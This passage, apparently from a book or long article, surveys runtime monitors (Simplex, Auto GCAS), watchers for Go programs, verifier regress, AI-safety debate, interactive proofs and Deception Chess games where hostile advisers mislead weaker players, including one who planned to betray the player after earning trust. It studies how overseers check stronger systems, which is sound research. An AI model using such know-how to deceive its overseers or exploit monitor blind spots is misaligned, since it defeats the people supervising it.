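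*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, a companion article in Communications of the ACM, argues that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees. The Etzionis' example is a household circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. But *Keeping AI Legal* predicts that guardians will become smarter as the programs they oversee improve. Both claims can be right because they apply to guardians with different jobs. A circuit breaker can stay simple because it only has to detect excess current.

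### A simple monitor with a simple fallback

Safety engineers have worked out the circuit-breaker version in detail. Lui Sha of the University of Illinois published the idea, which became known as the *Simplex architecture*, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains it with a sorting task. A programmer has a fast sorting program that she can't verify, and a slow one, Bubble Sort, that she has proved correct. She combines them like this:

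1. The fast program can rearrange the list only through a small verified component, which doesn't let it add, remove or change an item.
2. When the fast program finishes, the component checks that the items are in order.
3. If they aren't, or if the fast program takes too long, Bubble Sort does the work.

The output is correct whatever the fast program does. For a million items, the check takes 999,999 comparisons, while Bubble Sort may need about 500 billion.

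The N-version programming of the 1980s relied on separately written programs failing on different inputs, but Simplex doesn't need that. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo summarises Sha's 2001 paper as saying that reliability depends on a simple, reliable core, not on the degree of diversity. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a second one based on the much older control laws of the 747. The first should keep the plane within the limits that the second can handle.

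A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore uses an easier test, checking whether the fallback could still control the aircraft after the command is carried out. The monitor rejects a command that fails this test and otherwise allows it, even though it might not be the right one.

This design would also let engineers replace the complex program without repeating the safety argument, since the argument concerns only the monitor and the fallback. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) warns that nobody seems to have stated the exact conditions under which this holds, and that a common way of certifying such systems violates them.

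### Acting before it is too late

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a watcher that has saved lives, the ground-collision system Auto GCAS. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 12 saves and 13 pilots.

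Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now, and it starts the recovery when that path would come too close to the ground, without assessing how well the pilot is flying.

A watcher that waited for an actual violation would act too late. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it will. If the car is at distance d, travels at speed v and can brake at a rate a, it can stop in time only if

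v² ≤ 2ad

A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared and has 25 metres left to stop can safely travel at no more than 20 metres per second. A monitor can enforce this limit without knowing why the driver is accelerating.

Hobbs and colleagues call a set of states safe if the controller can keep the system inside it forever. The won positions in Go form a similar set. From each of them, the player has at least one sound move, meaning one that keeps him in the set whatever the opponent replies. But computing the won positions of Go requires solving the game, whereas a car's safe set takes one line of algebra.

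Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that computing a safe set in advance can become intractable for complex systems. Engineers can instead simulate the fallback from the current state, as Auto GCAS does, though this takes onboard computing power. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the trade-off between safe regions calculated beforehand, which take little computation to use but are overcautious, and those calculated on the spot, which are less cautious but strain small computers. For an F-16, one simulated recovery is enough because the manoeuvre is short and the aircraft has no opponent. A Go watcher would need a proof tree to show that its fallback wins against every reply.

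The full Simplex design works in a few positions. In chess endings with up to seven pieces, a tablebase can serve as both monitor and fallback. If the program's move throws away a win or a draw, the watcher plays a move from the tablebase instead. In Go, suppose White gets 7.5 points of compensation and Benson's procedure proves that black stones on at least 185 of the 361 points are safe. Black then wins even by passing for the rest of the game, so passing is a verified fallback. This rarely happens, because Black plays only about 125 stones in a 250-move game.

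A badly designed filter can do harm. Wang and colleagues' patch against the pass trick, for example, was a filter that forced KataGo to move in standoffs where any move loses stones. In Hobbs and colleagues' terms, the patch lacked *viability*, the property that a safe action always remains available.

### What a watcher of a Go program could observe

In most Go positions no safe set is available, so a watcher has to rely on warning signs.

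A watcher program could look for illegal and self-destructive moves. A short program can catch every illegal move and detect when a player fills an eye that his own group needs. But it would have flagged little in the ring games, where KataGo's moves were legal and mostly looked harmless. It would also raise false alarms over good sacrifices. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds a similar gap in work on self-driving cars. Most filters check for collisions and road boundaries but don't check whether a command still allows the car to complete its journey.

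Sudden changes in the program's own evaluation are more informative. A watcher could take the chosen move, search the resulting position, and raise an alarm if the win rate drops. This would have caught the rook move to e8 that Leela recommended and then scored as lost. In many of the ring games, KataGo's estimate collapsed too late for an alarm to save the stones. Evaluations can also change suddenly when nothing is wrong, for example when a search resolves a complicated fight.

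A longer search catches some mistakes earlier. It corrected most of KataGo's errors in one set of ring positions, but none in a harder set. The watcher should react only when the longer search rates the chosen move as clearly worse, because the two searches can prefer different moves that are both sound. However, anyone who can run the longer search at every turn should let the program use it to choose its moves instead of adding a watcher.

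Finally, a watcher could flag positions unlike those in the program's training games, without having to evaluate who is winning. Rings were rare in KataGo's self-play, so such a watcher might have flagged them before anybody knew they were a problem. But nearly every middlegame position is new if one compares the whole board, so the designer has to choose which features to compare. Around any one of its stones, a ring looks ordinary, and a designer who had never thought of rings could easily choose features that miss them. Programs have also misread ladders, which are among the most familiar patterns in the game, so a watcher that flags only unfamiliar positions might miss those errors.

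Unfamiliar moves can be good. A watcher that flagged moves as strange when AlphaGo's policy network gave them a low prior would have flagged move 37.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a program's moves is a serious error, and a watcher catches 90 percent of these errors but wrongly flags 1 percent of the good moves. In a million moves, the watcher would flag 900 of the 1,000 errors and 9,990 of the 999,000 good moves. Only 900 of its 10,890 alarms, about 8 percent, would be real.

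The general formula, with e for the error rate, c for the share of errors caught and f for the share of good moves flagged, is

share of alarms that are real = e·c / (e·c + (1 − e)·f)

The same watcher does worse as the player improves:

| Error rate | Real alarms per million moves | False alarms per million moves | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
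| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 29,000 | 31 | 10,000 | 0.3% |

The last row uses the error rate that Haque and colleagues measured for Leela in four-piece endings. Nobody knows the rate for ordinary Go positions, and an adversary can raise it greatly by steering the game towards positions the program plays badly.

If a program makes 1 error in every 1,000 moves and plays 125 moves a game, its watcher would raise about 1.4 alarms per game, and about one game in nine would contain an alarm for a real error. Only 8.3 percent of alarms would be real. Catching every error would raise that share to just 9.1 percent, while flagging a tenth as many good moves would raise it to 47 percent.

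An alarm that is usually false can still be useful because it shows where to look harder. In the example, the chance of an error is 8.3 percent when the alarm sounds, compared with 0.1 percent before. If the program repeats each flagged search with 50 times as many visits, its total computing rises by only a little over half. This also answers the objection to using a longer search as the watcher, provided that a test that takes less computing triggers it.

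Automatic intervention is riskier. Suppose a fallback program chooses the move whenever the alarm sounds. Since 8.3 percent of the flagged moves are errors, this helps only if the fallback errs in fewer than 8.3 percent of those positions. If the main program errs once in 29,000 moves, the fallback has to err in fewer than 0.3 percent of the flagged positions. A simple fallback is therefore least useful with the strongest programs.

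The designers of Auto GCAS took false alarms seriously. Their requirements, in order of priority, were to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from this that an intervention with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

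A Go watcher normally can't wait until the last safe moment to intervene, because nobody knows when that is. Automatic emergency brakes, which watch a car's driver, are less reliable watchers. The Etzionis cite them as an example of autonomous programs that need oversight themselves, and mention complaints about sudden stops that endanger other cars.

### Weaker, equal and stronger watchers

To improve on warning signs, a watcher program has to judge the move itself. If it is weaker than the playing program, it will reject strong moves whose value it can't detect, just as human commentators doubted AlphaGo's move 37. If it is about equally strong, it may share the playing program's faults. If it is stronger, it should choose the moves instead, but then its moves need checking.

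Kim and colleagues found that language models used to grade other models' work can share those models' faults.

Some designs from 2026 give learned programs only part of the job. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering work, AI agents make proposals, conventional validated software checks them, and fixed rules decide between them. This works where engineers have such software. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) deals with AI agents that change the settings of cloud computers, where the question is often whether a change makes sense. Its gate can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but the judgement about the change is still probabilistic, and its value depends on how well the judges' confidence matches their accuracy.

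In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which Sha co-wrote, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck. They propose letting the learned components and the monitors exchange information while keeping the formal guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats runtime monitoring as a complement to testing and verification before release. Monitoring limits the consequences of a learned controller's mistakes but doesn't make the controller more reliable.

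### The regress of verifiers

Adding a watcher for the watcher leads to an old problem, which Yampolskiy (2016) introduces with mathematical proofs in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*. Whoever checks a proof can make a mistake, so somebody has to check the checker, and somebody else has to check that person. Each extra check can raise our confidence, but never to certainty. The chain usually ends with a single human whose mind nobody can verify. A verifier that certifies itself doesn't help, because an error in it might make it report that it is correct. Yampolskiy concludes that AI is unverifiable, and so potentially unsafe.

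*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues formally that, for AI systems that can modify themselves, a weaker overseer has a blind spot where harmful changes can go undetected. An overseer of the same kind faces the same undecidable problem, meaning one that no procedure can answer in every case. This argument doesn't carry over directly to Go, where the program's weights are fixed and the board is finite. A computer could therefore determine in principle whether any move is sound, but the calculation is too large to carry out.

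Extra layers also help less when the watchers share faults. Suppose each layer catches 90 percent of the errors that reach it. Two layers would reduce an error rate of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 if their misses were independent. But if all the watchers miss the same 5 percent of errors, no number of layers can bring the rate below 1 in 20,000.

A watcher may have an easier job than the player, which is the best reply to the regress. Sha's monitor checks whether a list is sorted without being able to sort one, and Lean's kernel checks proofs that it could never have found. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) extends this to the fallback, replacing the advance proof that it is safe with checks at run time. In one of the paper's case studies, a group of F-16s provably avoided collisions under the control of neural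 networks that sometimes issued unsafe commands. When each checker is much simpler than what it checks, the chain soon reaches a program short enough for people to examine closely. Yampolskiy is right that they could still overlook something, but that doubt applies to any calculation.

Checking a move in Go is easier than choosing one only in some respects. The watcher can spend all its time on the move the player chose, but tree search already gives that move most of the visits. In the earlier worked example, the chosen move received about 650 of the first 1,000 visits, so a watcher with the same budget could give it only about one and a half times as many.

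A watcher is much more useful when it checks something narrower, such as whether the opponent can capture a particular chain. A program far too weak to play against KataGo might have found the saving move that KataGo missed in the ring games, if it counted liberties exactly and read out captures. Nobody knows of a narrower check that would settle whether a quiet move like move 37 is sound.

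## Debate, interactive proofs and advisers who may lie

No watcher program can settle whether a quiet move like move 37 is sound, but a critic can challenge the move by naming a reply. The move's defender answers, the critic names another reply, and they continue until the game ends. A judge who knows only the rules can then see who won.

### One line in place of a tree

Suppose a player claims that his move wins. His opponent has three replies, the player has three answers to each, and then the game ends. These are the results for the player:

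| Opponent's reply | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | win | loss | loss |
| B | loss | loss | win |
| C | loss | win | loss |

The claim is true because every row contains a win. A proof tree would have three lines, each giving a winning answer for one row. In a debate, a challenger picks a row, the defender picks an answer, and the judge looks at one result. A defender who knows the table wins whichever row the challenger picks.

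Now change the win in row C to a loss. The claim becomes false, and the challenger can refute it by picking C.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) used Go to introduce the idea of debate. A novice can't judge a move that AlphaZero recommends, but he can ask another copy of AlphaZero for a countermove, have the two copies play on to the end, and count the score. Such a debate is a single game of about 150 moves, while a proof tree for Go has about 10^180 lines. The difference grows quickly with the length of the game.

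The judge can rely on one line instead of the whole tree only if both debaters play well. If the challenger picks row A in the changed table, the challenger loses and the judge accepts a false claim. A defender can also lose when his claim is true, as happens in the original table if he gives answer 1 to reply B.

Longer games make such slips more likely. Suppose the challenger can refute a bad move only by finding 20 moves in a row, and he finds each one 90 percent of the time. Against a defender who makes no mistakes, he succeeds in 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, of debates.

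KataGo has lost debates of this kind when it was right, for example in some of the winning endgame positions it played against Husna and Müller's exact solver.

Irving and colleagues want the debaters to be equally strong, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other can't refute. They suggest giving both the same weights. But two copies of KataGo would share blind spots, so neither would attack a ring of stones that both wrongly thought safe. KataGo's win rate is also a forecast of how games between two copies end, so playing one more such game adds little. It is much better to test KataGo against a challenger trained to beat it.

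The result also doesn't show where the loser went wrong. Irving and colleagues remark that an amateur can easily see who won a game of Go but can hardly tell which moves were mistakes. If the debater defending move 37 lost, the move might still be sound, and the mistake might have come 50 moves later.

### Random questions to one prover

In an *interactive proof*, a weak checker questions a single powerful prover whom it doesn't trust. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced such proofs in the 1980s, and László Babai proposed a similar idea independently. The checker may use random numbers, and its running time must grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The procedure has to meet two conditions:

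- If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the checker with probability at least 2/3.
- If the claim is false, no prover can convince the checker with probability above 1/3.

Repeating the procedure and taking the majority verdict makes the chance of error as small as the checker likes.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE. These include generalised chess and Go when the length of the game is limited.

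The method turns a game tree into algebra. Take a tiny game in which the opponent picks x, the player then picks y, and both must choose 0 or 1. The player wins if the numbers match. The formula

p(x, y) = 1 − x − y + 2xy

equals 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The player has a winning answer to x if either choice of y wins, which a second formula expresses:

q(x) = 1 − (1 − p(x, 0))(1 − p(x, 1)) = 1 − x + x²

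He can answer everything if q(0) · q(1) = 1. The checker could easily work this out for such a small game, but in a large one it needs the prover's help:

1. The prover sends q(x) = 1 − x + x². The checker confirms that q(0) · q(1) = 1.
2. The checker picks a random number, say 5, and calculates q(5) = 21. Nobody can play a 5 in this game, but the formula still has a value there.
3. The prover sends p(5, y) = −4 + 9y. Its values at 0 and 1 are −4 and 5, and the checker confirms that 1 − (1 + 4)(1 − 5) = 21.
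4. The checker picks another random number, say 3. The prover's formula gives 23. The checker also works out p(5, 3) directly from the rules, gets 23, and accepts the claim.

Now suppose the player wins only if both numbers are 0, so that p(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y). He has no answer to x = 1, and the correct q(x) is 1 − x. A dishonest prover has to send a different formula, such as q(x) = 1, to pass step 1. The two formulas agree only at x = 0. When the checker picks x = 5, the prover has to defend the value 1, but the correct value is −4. Unless he is very lucky, he must lie again in step 3, and in step 4 the checker calculates the value itself and catches him.

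The algebra makes a lie about either branch show up at almost every number the checker might pick, whereas a checker that looked at one branch at random would miss the lie half the time. In the full procedure, the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime, and extra steps keep the formulas short.

### Two provers and a referee

A debate needs no random numbers, because the opponent looks for the lie. Irving and colleagues show that a debate between perfect players can decide any problem in PSPACE, with the judge's work and the number of statements growing only polynomially with the problem's size. One example is Go with a limit on the number of turns.

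If the referee can question two competing provers in private, the procedure can decide harder problems. Neither prover knows what the other has heard or answered, so neither can fit its lies to the other's answers. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian proved in 1997 that such *refereed games* can decide every problem in EXPTIME. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo had already shown that these games can't decide any problem outside it.

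| Procedure | Problems covered | Generalised games included |
|---|---|---|
| Written proof | NP | None of those below, if NP differs from PSPACE |
| One prover, random questions | PSPACE | Chess and Go of limited length |
| Two debaters in public | PSPACE | Chess and Go of limited length |
| Two provers, private questions | EXPTIME | Also unlimited chess and Go with the basic ko rule |

Unlimited Go with the superko rule may or may not belong in the last row.

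### What the prover would have to calculate

These theorems limit the checker's work but not the prover's. For a real Go position, the first formula in Shamir's procedure summarises the entire game tree. This formula shows the checker who wins, so an honest prover has to solve the position before sending it, and no computer can do that for an ordinary middlegame.

An approximate value, such as a KataGo win-rate estimate of 0.58, doesn't help either, because the equations need exact values and the checker would reject a formula that was nearly right. Debate requires less, because a debater only has to find sound moves, and a strong program often finds them without knowing the position's true value.

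Interactive proofs are much more practical for a calculation that somebody can carry out. Cryptographic proofs showing that a network produced a certain output use similar algebra, but the prover doesn't have to solve the game.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) tries to reduce the honest debater's work in the same way. It describes debates in which the side arguing for the right answer has the higher expected reward even when its computing time is limited. But the method requires a calculation of manageable length that settles the question, and nobody has one for a quiet Go move.

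### Models that prove their own answers

Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues proposed *self-proving models* in 2024. Such a model gives an answer and then proves it to a fixed checking program. The model may sometimes fail to produce a proof, but the checker will almost never accept a wrong answer, whatever the model does.

In their main experiment, they trained a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 48 and 18, the answer is 6. The proof consists of the numbers −1 and 3, because −1 × 48 + 3 × 18 = 6. Any number that divides both 48 and 18 must therefore divide 6, and the checker can verify that 6 divides both. The model can learn from examples of successful proofs, and then from its own attempts that the checker accepts.

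KataGo's record shows that it usually plays well, but not whether a particular move is a mistake. A self-proving model would settle that question for each move it proved correct.

A chess program could give such proofs for short forced mates, and a Go program could list stones that pass Benson's test. For move 37, the designers would first need a checking procedure in which the prover could do its part in a reasonable time. Training can teach a network to produce proofs only if proofs of manageable size exist.

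### Debating something other than a game

Irving and colleagues wanted to use debate to train AI systems on questions that their human supervisors can't answer. Two copies of a system argue in words, and a person decides which one made the most true and useful statements. The method's central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Go suits this plan unusually well because its rules decide who won. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) observes that any two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss can serve as a debate about who wins, but acknowledges that few problems take that form. For other questions, the debaters have to narrow their disagreement to something the judge can check.

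Irving and colleagues explain this with a debate about counting prime numbers. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven:

1. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. She says four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the upper half.
2. She splits it into one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes 12 to 15.
3. She splits that into one prime in 12 and 13, and one in 14 and 15. Bob disputes the second pair.
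4. She has to say that 15 is the prime. The judge checks and finds that it is 3 × 5.

Each round halves the range, so a dispute about all the numbers below 2^60 takes about 60 rounds. The judge checks only a few additions and tests one number.

They also tried debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels. When the pixels were random, it recognised 59.4 percent of the digits. In the debate, both debaters saw the whole image and chose three pixels each, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 percent, but only to 74.4 percent if the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance.

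The debaters could not lie about a pixel, just as Go players cannot make up a legal move or a final score. People judging a debate in words have no such protection against lies. They may also trust a false statement because they already believed it. Irving and colleagues discuss this danger at length.

### A mistake that nobody can find

Bob can win the debate about primes because he knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. But an honest debater may know that a conclusion is wrong and still be unable to find the faulty step. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, ran into this in their debates between people, and in 2020 they described it as the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

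For example, in 1876 Édouard Lucas proved that 2^67 − 1 is not prime, by a method that didn't reveal any factors. Suppose that a year later Alice claims the number is prime because no number from 2 to its square root, about 12 billion, divides it. She splits that range in half and says that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows from Lucas's proof that one of her statements is false, but he has to guess which.

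He would need about 34 correct guesses in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 12 billion. If he guesses wrong once, the debate ends at a number that isn't a factor, and Alice wins. She doesn't need to know where the factor is either. Frank Nelson Cole published the factors only in 1903, and the smaller one is 193,707,721.

Bob could show the judge Lucas's calculation instead, but for many questions he would have no such independent proof. The judge can't reject every long argument in which Bob fails to find a flaw, because some of those arguments may be correct.

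Go players can end up in Bob's position. The proof that Black can at least draw when White gets no compensation doesn't show which moves to play, so a player who had to defend this true claim by playing a game could lose.

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed *prover–estimator debate* as a remedy. The prover breaks an argument into steps, and the estimator gives each step a probability of being true. The prover then has to argue that a particular estimate is too high or too low. Suppose the estimator judges that one of 100 steps is probably wrong but can't identify which. It can give each step a probability of 99 percent. If the steps are independent, the probability that they are all true is only 37 percent. To defend the argument, the prover must show that some of these estimates are wrong, which is hard if it can't find the flaw either.

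But a correct argument with 100 such steps would look equally doubtful. The guarantee therefore requires a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Many Go positions probably don't meet this condition, since a single liberty can decide a whole game.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how much of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose a computer circuit of s simple gates can answer a question. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that gate. The judge reads at most

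log₂ s + 3

bits: the gate's number, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit of about a million gates, that is 23 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that whenever a debate can decide a question at all, the judge needs to read only a number of bits that grows like the logarithm of the question's length. (The exact class of problems is PSPACE with a limited amount of extra advice for each input length.)

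The result applies to debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds Alice's mistake. It reduces the judge's reading time, which was already short for a game of Go, but doesn't help a debater find a refutation.

### An adviser who may want the player to lose

People often get advice from one program without a second program to challenge it. Miller and colleagues proposed using chess to study how far a person can trust such an adviser. Before the game, a random draw gives the player either a friendly program, whose advice is meant to help him win, or a hostile one, whose advice is meant to make him lose. He knows the odds but not which program he got. Both programs play far better than he does.

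Even a player who can't judge the advice may do well to follow it. Let p be the chance that the adviser is friendly, U his chance of winning alone, F his chance if he follows a friendly adviser and H his chance if he follows a hostile one. Following every piece of advice is better than ignoring it if

p · F + (1 − p) · H > U

With U = 0.5, F = 0.95 and H = 0, the probability that the adviser is friendly has to be above 53 percent. In a nearly lost position, with U = 0.02 and F = 0.5, 4 percent is enough. Miller and colleagues want to avoid such positions in their tests, because a player who follows advice blindly teaches them nothing about telling good advice from bad.

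A friendly adviser would like to prove itself by doing something a hostile one would never do. The proposal illustrates this with a row of doors. One hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. The player gets advice before opening each of two doors. If the first piece of advice leads to the great prize, he can trust the second, because a hostile adviser would never give the great prize away. This reasoning fails if another door hides a trap that works only when opened second and does more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile adviser would then give him the great prize to win his trust, so the first piece of advice no longer proves that the adviser is friendly.

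Chess resembles the game with the trap, because a hostile adviser can recommend twenty excellent moves and then one that loses. The adviser takes some risk, since the excellent moves may put the player so far ahead that he can win without further help. A friendly adviser may have to recommend a weaker move that the player can understand, because the strongest move may look so strange that he rejects it.

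Miller and colleagues wanted to train the player, the opponent and both kinds of adviser by machine learning, and later replace the player with people. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, so the researchers could see when the advice changed that choice. They would also look for the value of p at which the player began to follow the advice. In one variant, a friendly and a hostile adviser would debate in front of the player. The proposal reports no experiments.

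### Two games of Deception Chess

In autumn 2023 members of the online forum LessWrong tried a version with human advisers, after a suggestion by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A weak player faced a chess program that was supposed to be stronger than him. Three still stronger players advised him in an online chat. One was honest and two wanted him to lose. Only two games took place. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) is the organiser's report of the first.

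| | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Alex, very roughly 800–900 | Max, new to chess |
| Opponent | Komodo 12, officially 1600 | Komodo 10, officially 1400 |
| Advisers | Up to about 1500–1600 | About 1900 on Chess.com |
| Time limit | 3 hours in total | 3 hours in total |
| Result | Alex won | Max lost |

The ratings come from different scales. Alex's and his advisers' ratings are rough equivalents on the US Chess Federation's scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent scores about ten points out of eleven. Zane thought Komodo 12 would rate only 1200 to 1300 on that scale.

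Alex tried to judge the moves rather than the advisers. He found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones, and he felt that he was playing better than usual. But after the game he thought there was a 70 percent chance that the honest adviser was a forum member called aphyer, who was actually one of the liars.

Aphyer had planned to give good advice at first and betray Alex later, but Komodo's position collapsed before he could. He thought he could probably have ruined Alex's game if it had lasted another 15 moves. At move 21, he warned Alex that a strong-looking queen move might get the queen trapped. He had made up the danger to steer Alex towards a weaker move, but computer analysis later showed that the danger was real and that the lie had saved Alex from a serious mistake, which Zane, the honest adviser, had supported.

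Zane also recommended a pawn advance at move 30, a sacrifice that would have simplified the game into an easy win. The others found it suspicious, and Alex played something else. Miller and colleagues had predicted that a friendly adviser would face this difficulty when its best move looks odd.

In the second game, Max had trouble with chess notation and sometimes played a different move from the one his advisers meant. At move 22, a liar told him to take a rook. The honest adviser called this a horrible blunder, but time was short and Max took the rook at once. His opponent captured his queen and checkmated him twelve moves after the blunder. Max said afterwards that he had been sure the adviser who suggested taking the rook was lying, though he hadn't realised there were two liars. When he learned there was a second liar, he identified him with 90 percent confidence.

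The player who lost had identified both liars, even though the player who won had trusted one. With one win in two games, the true success rate could be almost anywhere from 1 to 99 percent. Zane found the first game hopeful and the second worrying, because the liars seemed to gain an advantage as the gap in skill widened. Max couldn't follow lines of more than one or two moves, so the advisers had to argue from general principles, and the honest one struggled to show that his principles were the right ones. That is a plausible explanation for the loss, but time pressure and the mix-ups over notation could also account for it.

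Forum participants disagreed about those mix-ups. One argued that a beginner who gets the notation wrong would lose even with three honest advisers. Another replied that people who take advice from much more capable AI systems will also be confused, and that good advisers should prevent such errors. Others asked for comparison games without advice. A comparison would have been especially useful for the first game, because Alex was close enough to his opponent's level that he might have won alone.

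For checking chess moves, the most important restriction was that the advisers couldn't play a disputed line out to the end of a game. Zane excluded this because nobody can test a plan for controlling a powerful AI system by trying it out somewhere else first. But someone checking a move by Stockfish can let a challenger play against it as often as they like, which is the best test of an unexplained move. Zane also barred the advisers from using chess programs, because they wouldn't be able to explain the programs' moves, so the experiment left out unexplained moves as well.

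### Debates in writing

Three weeks after the first game, another forum member, Willis (2023), published two chess positions in *AI debate*, each with conflicting advice. He wrote the arguments for both sides himself and asked readers to choose a move without a computer's help.

In the first position, the honest adviser wanted Black to move his queen to c5, and the deceptive one wanted him to exchange queens. Three readers, rated from about 1450 on Chess.com to 2100 on the US Chess Federation's scale, all preferred the exchange. The strongest reader called one of the honest adviser's arguments "total nonsense". The weakest first agreed with the honest adviser but became suspicious of a long line he couldn't check. He later found that the line left out the best move.

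Willis admitted that the exchange was only slightly worse, so the position was a poor test. But it shows how an honest but imperfect argument can look like a lie.

In the second position, readers could question the advisers, and the weakest of the three did so at length. He asked one adviser about the other's plan and told both, as a bluff, that he would follow neither. He became 75 percent confident in the deceptive adviser and played its move. The computer rated White about two pawns ahead after the honest adviser's move and two pawns behind after the one he chose.

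He had asked about several replies to that move but had accepted the deceptive adviser's assurance that Black couldn't safely capture a pawn on g4. That capture refuted the move. Even after following a computer's analysis for six moves by each side, he couldn't see why Black was winning. He thought he would have needed to ask the honest adviser at least two more questions. Under Willis's rules, the advisers could only answer questions and couldn't respond to each other, so the honest adviser had no chance to point out the capture.

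## What can be read inside the network

The advisers in Deception Chess could hide their real reasons. A neural network is easier to examine, because anyone who has the program can read all its weights. For any position, a computer can list every intermediate result, called an *activation*, between the board and the network's output. AlphaZero's chess network produces 16,384 unlabeled activations at each of its 20 layers. Researchers have worked out what some of them stand for, and have occasionally changed them to see what happens.

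### Looking for human ideas in AlphaZero

A *linear probe* is a simple formula that predicts a fact about the position from the activations alone. To build one for the fact "the opponent threatens checkmate", a researcher does the following:

1. She collects many positions and marks which ones contain the threat.
2. She runs the network on each position and records the activations z₁, z₂, … at one layer.
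3. She looks for weights w₁, w₂, … and a constant b that make the sum w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b high when the threat exists and low when it doesn't.
4. She tests the formula on new positions.

Training the probe doesn't change the network. If the probe does well, that layer contains the information in a form that is easy to extract. The probe's formula has to be simple, because a complicated one could compute the threat directly from the positions of the pieces.

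McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to test whether a network that had never seen a human game had learned human chess concepts. They defined 116 concepts, such as a pinned pawn, and added the parts of the hand-written evaluation formula in Stockfish 8. They took positions from 100,000 games in a chess database, trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions, and tested it on a separate set, which had 30,000 positions for most concepts. For comparison, they also trained probes on the board position itself and on a network with random weights.

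For concepts with a numerical value, they scored a probe by

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)

The preprint *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that probes could predict Stockfish's total score from the network's state after ten layers with an r² above 0.75, once the network had trained for 64,000 of its million steps. An r² of 1 means perfect prediction, and a probe that always answers with the average scores 0. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening mate in one, and their accuracy rose from layer to layer. The network therefore takes some account of the opponent's next move before any search begins.

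The probe for Stockfish's total score made some of its largest errors on 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because its search plays out exchanges before applying the formula, but AlphaZero's network has to take the capture into account itself.

Probes failed on a few concepts, mostly about pawns, but the network may still store that information in a form that a simple formula can't extract. When a probe succeeds, the network may have learned only something that tends to accompany the human concept. Even if the concept is there, the network may not use it when choosing a move.

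Researchers could change a concept in a position and see whether the network's move changes, but chess concepts are hard to change separately. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that shields its own king from check. Moving the queen to safety also exposes the king, which changes two things at once. Researchers could change the network's activations instead, but this may produce a combination of activations that no real position would, and the network's output may then mean little.

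### New ideas for four grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack, and gave move 37 as an example of such knowledge. Their method starts from the program's search:

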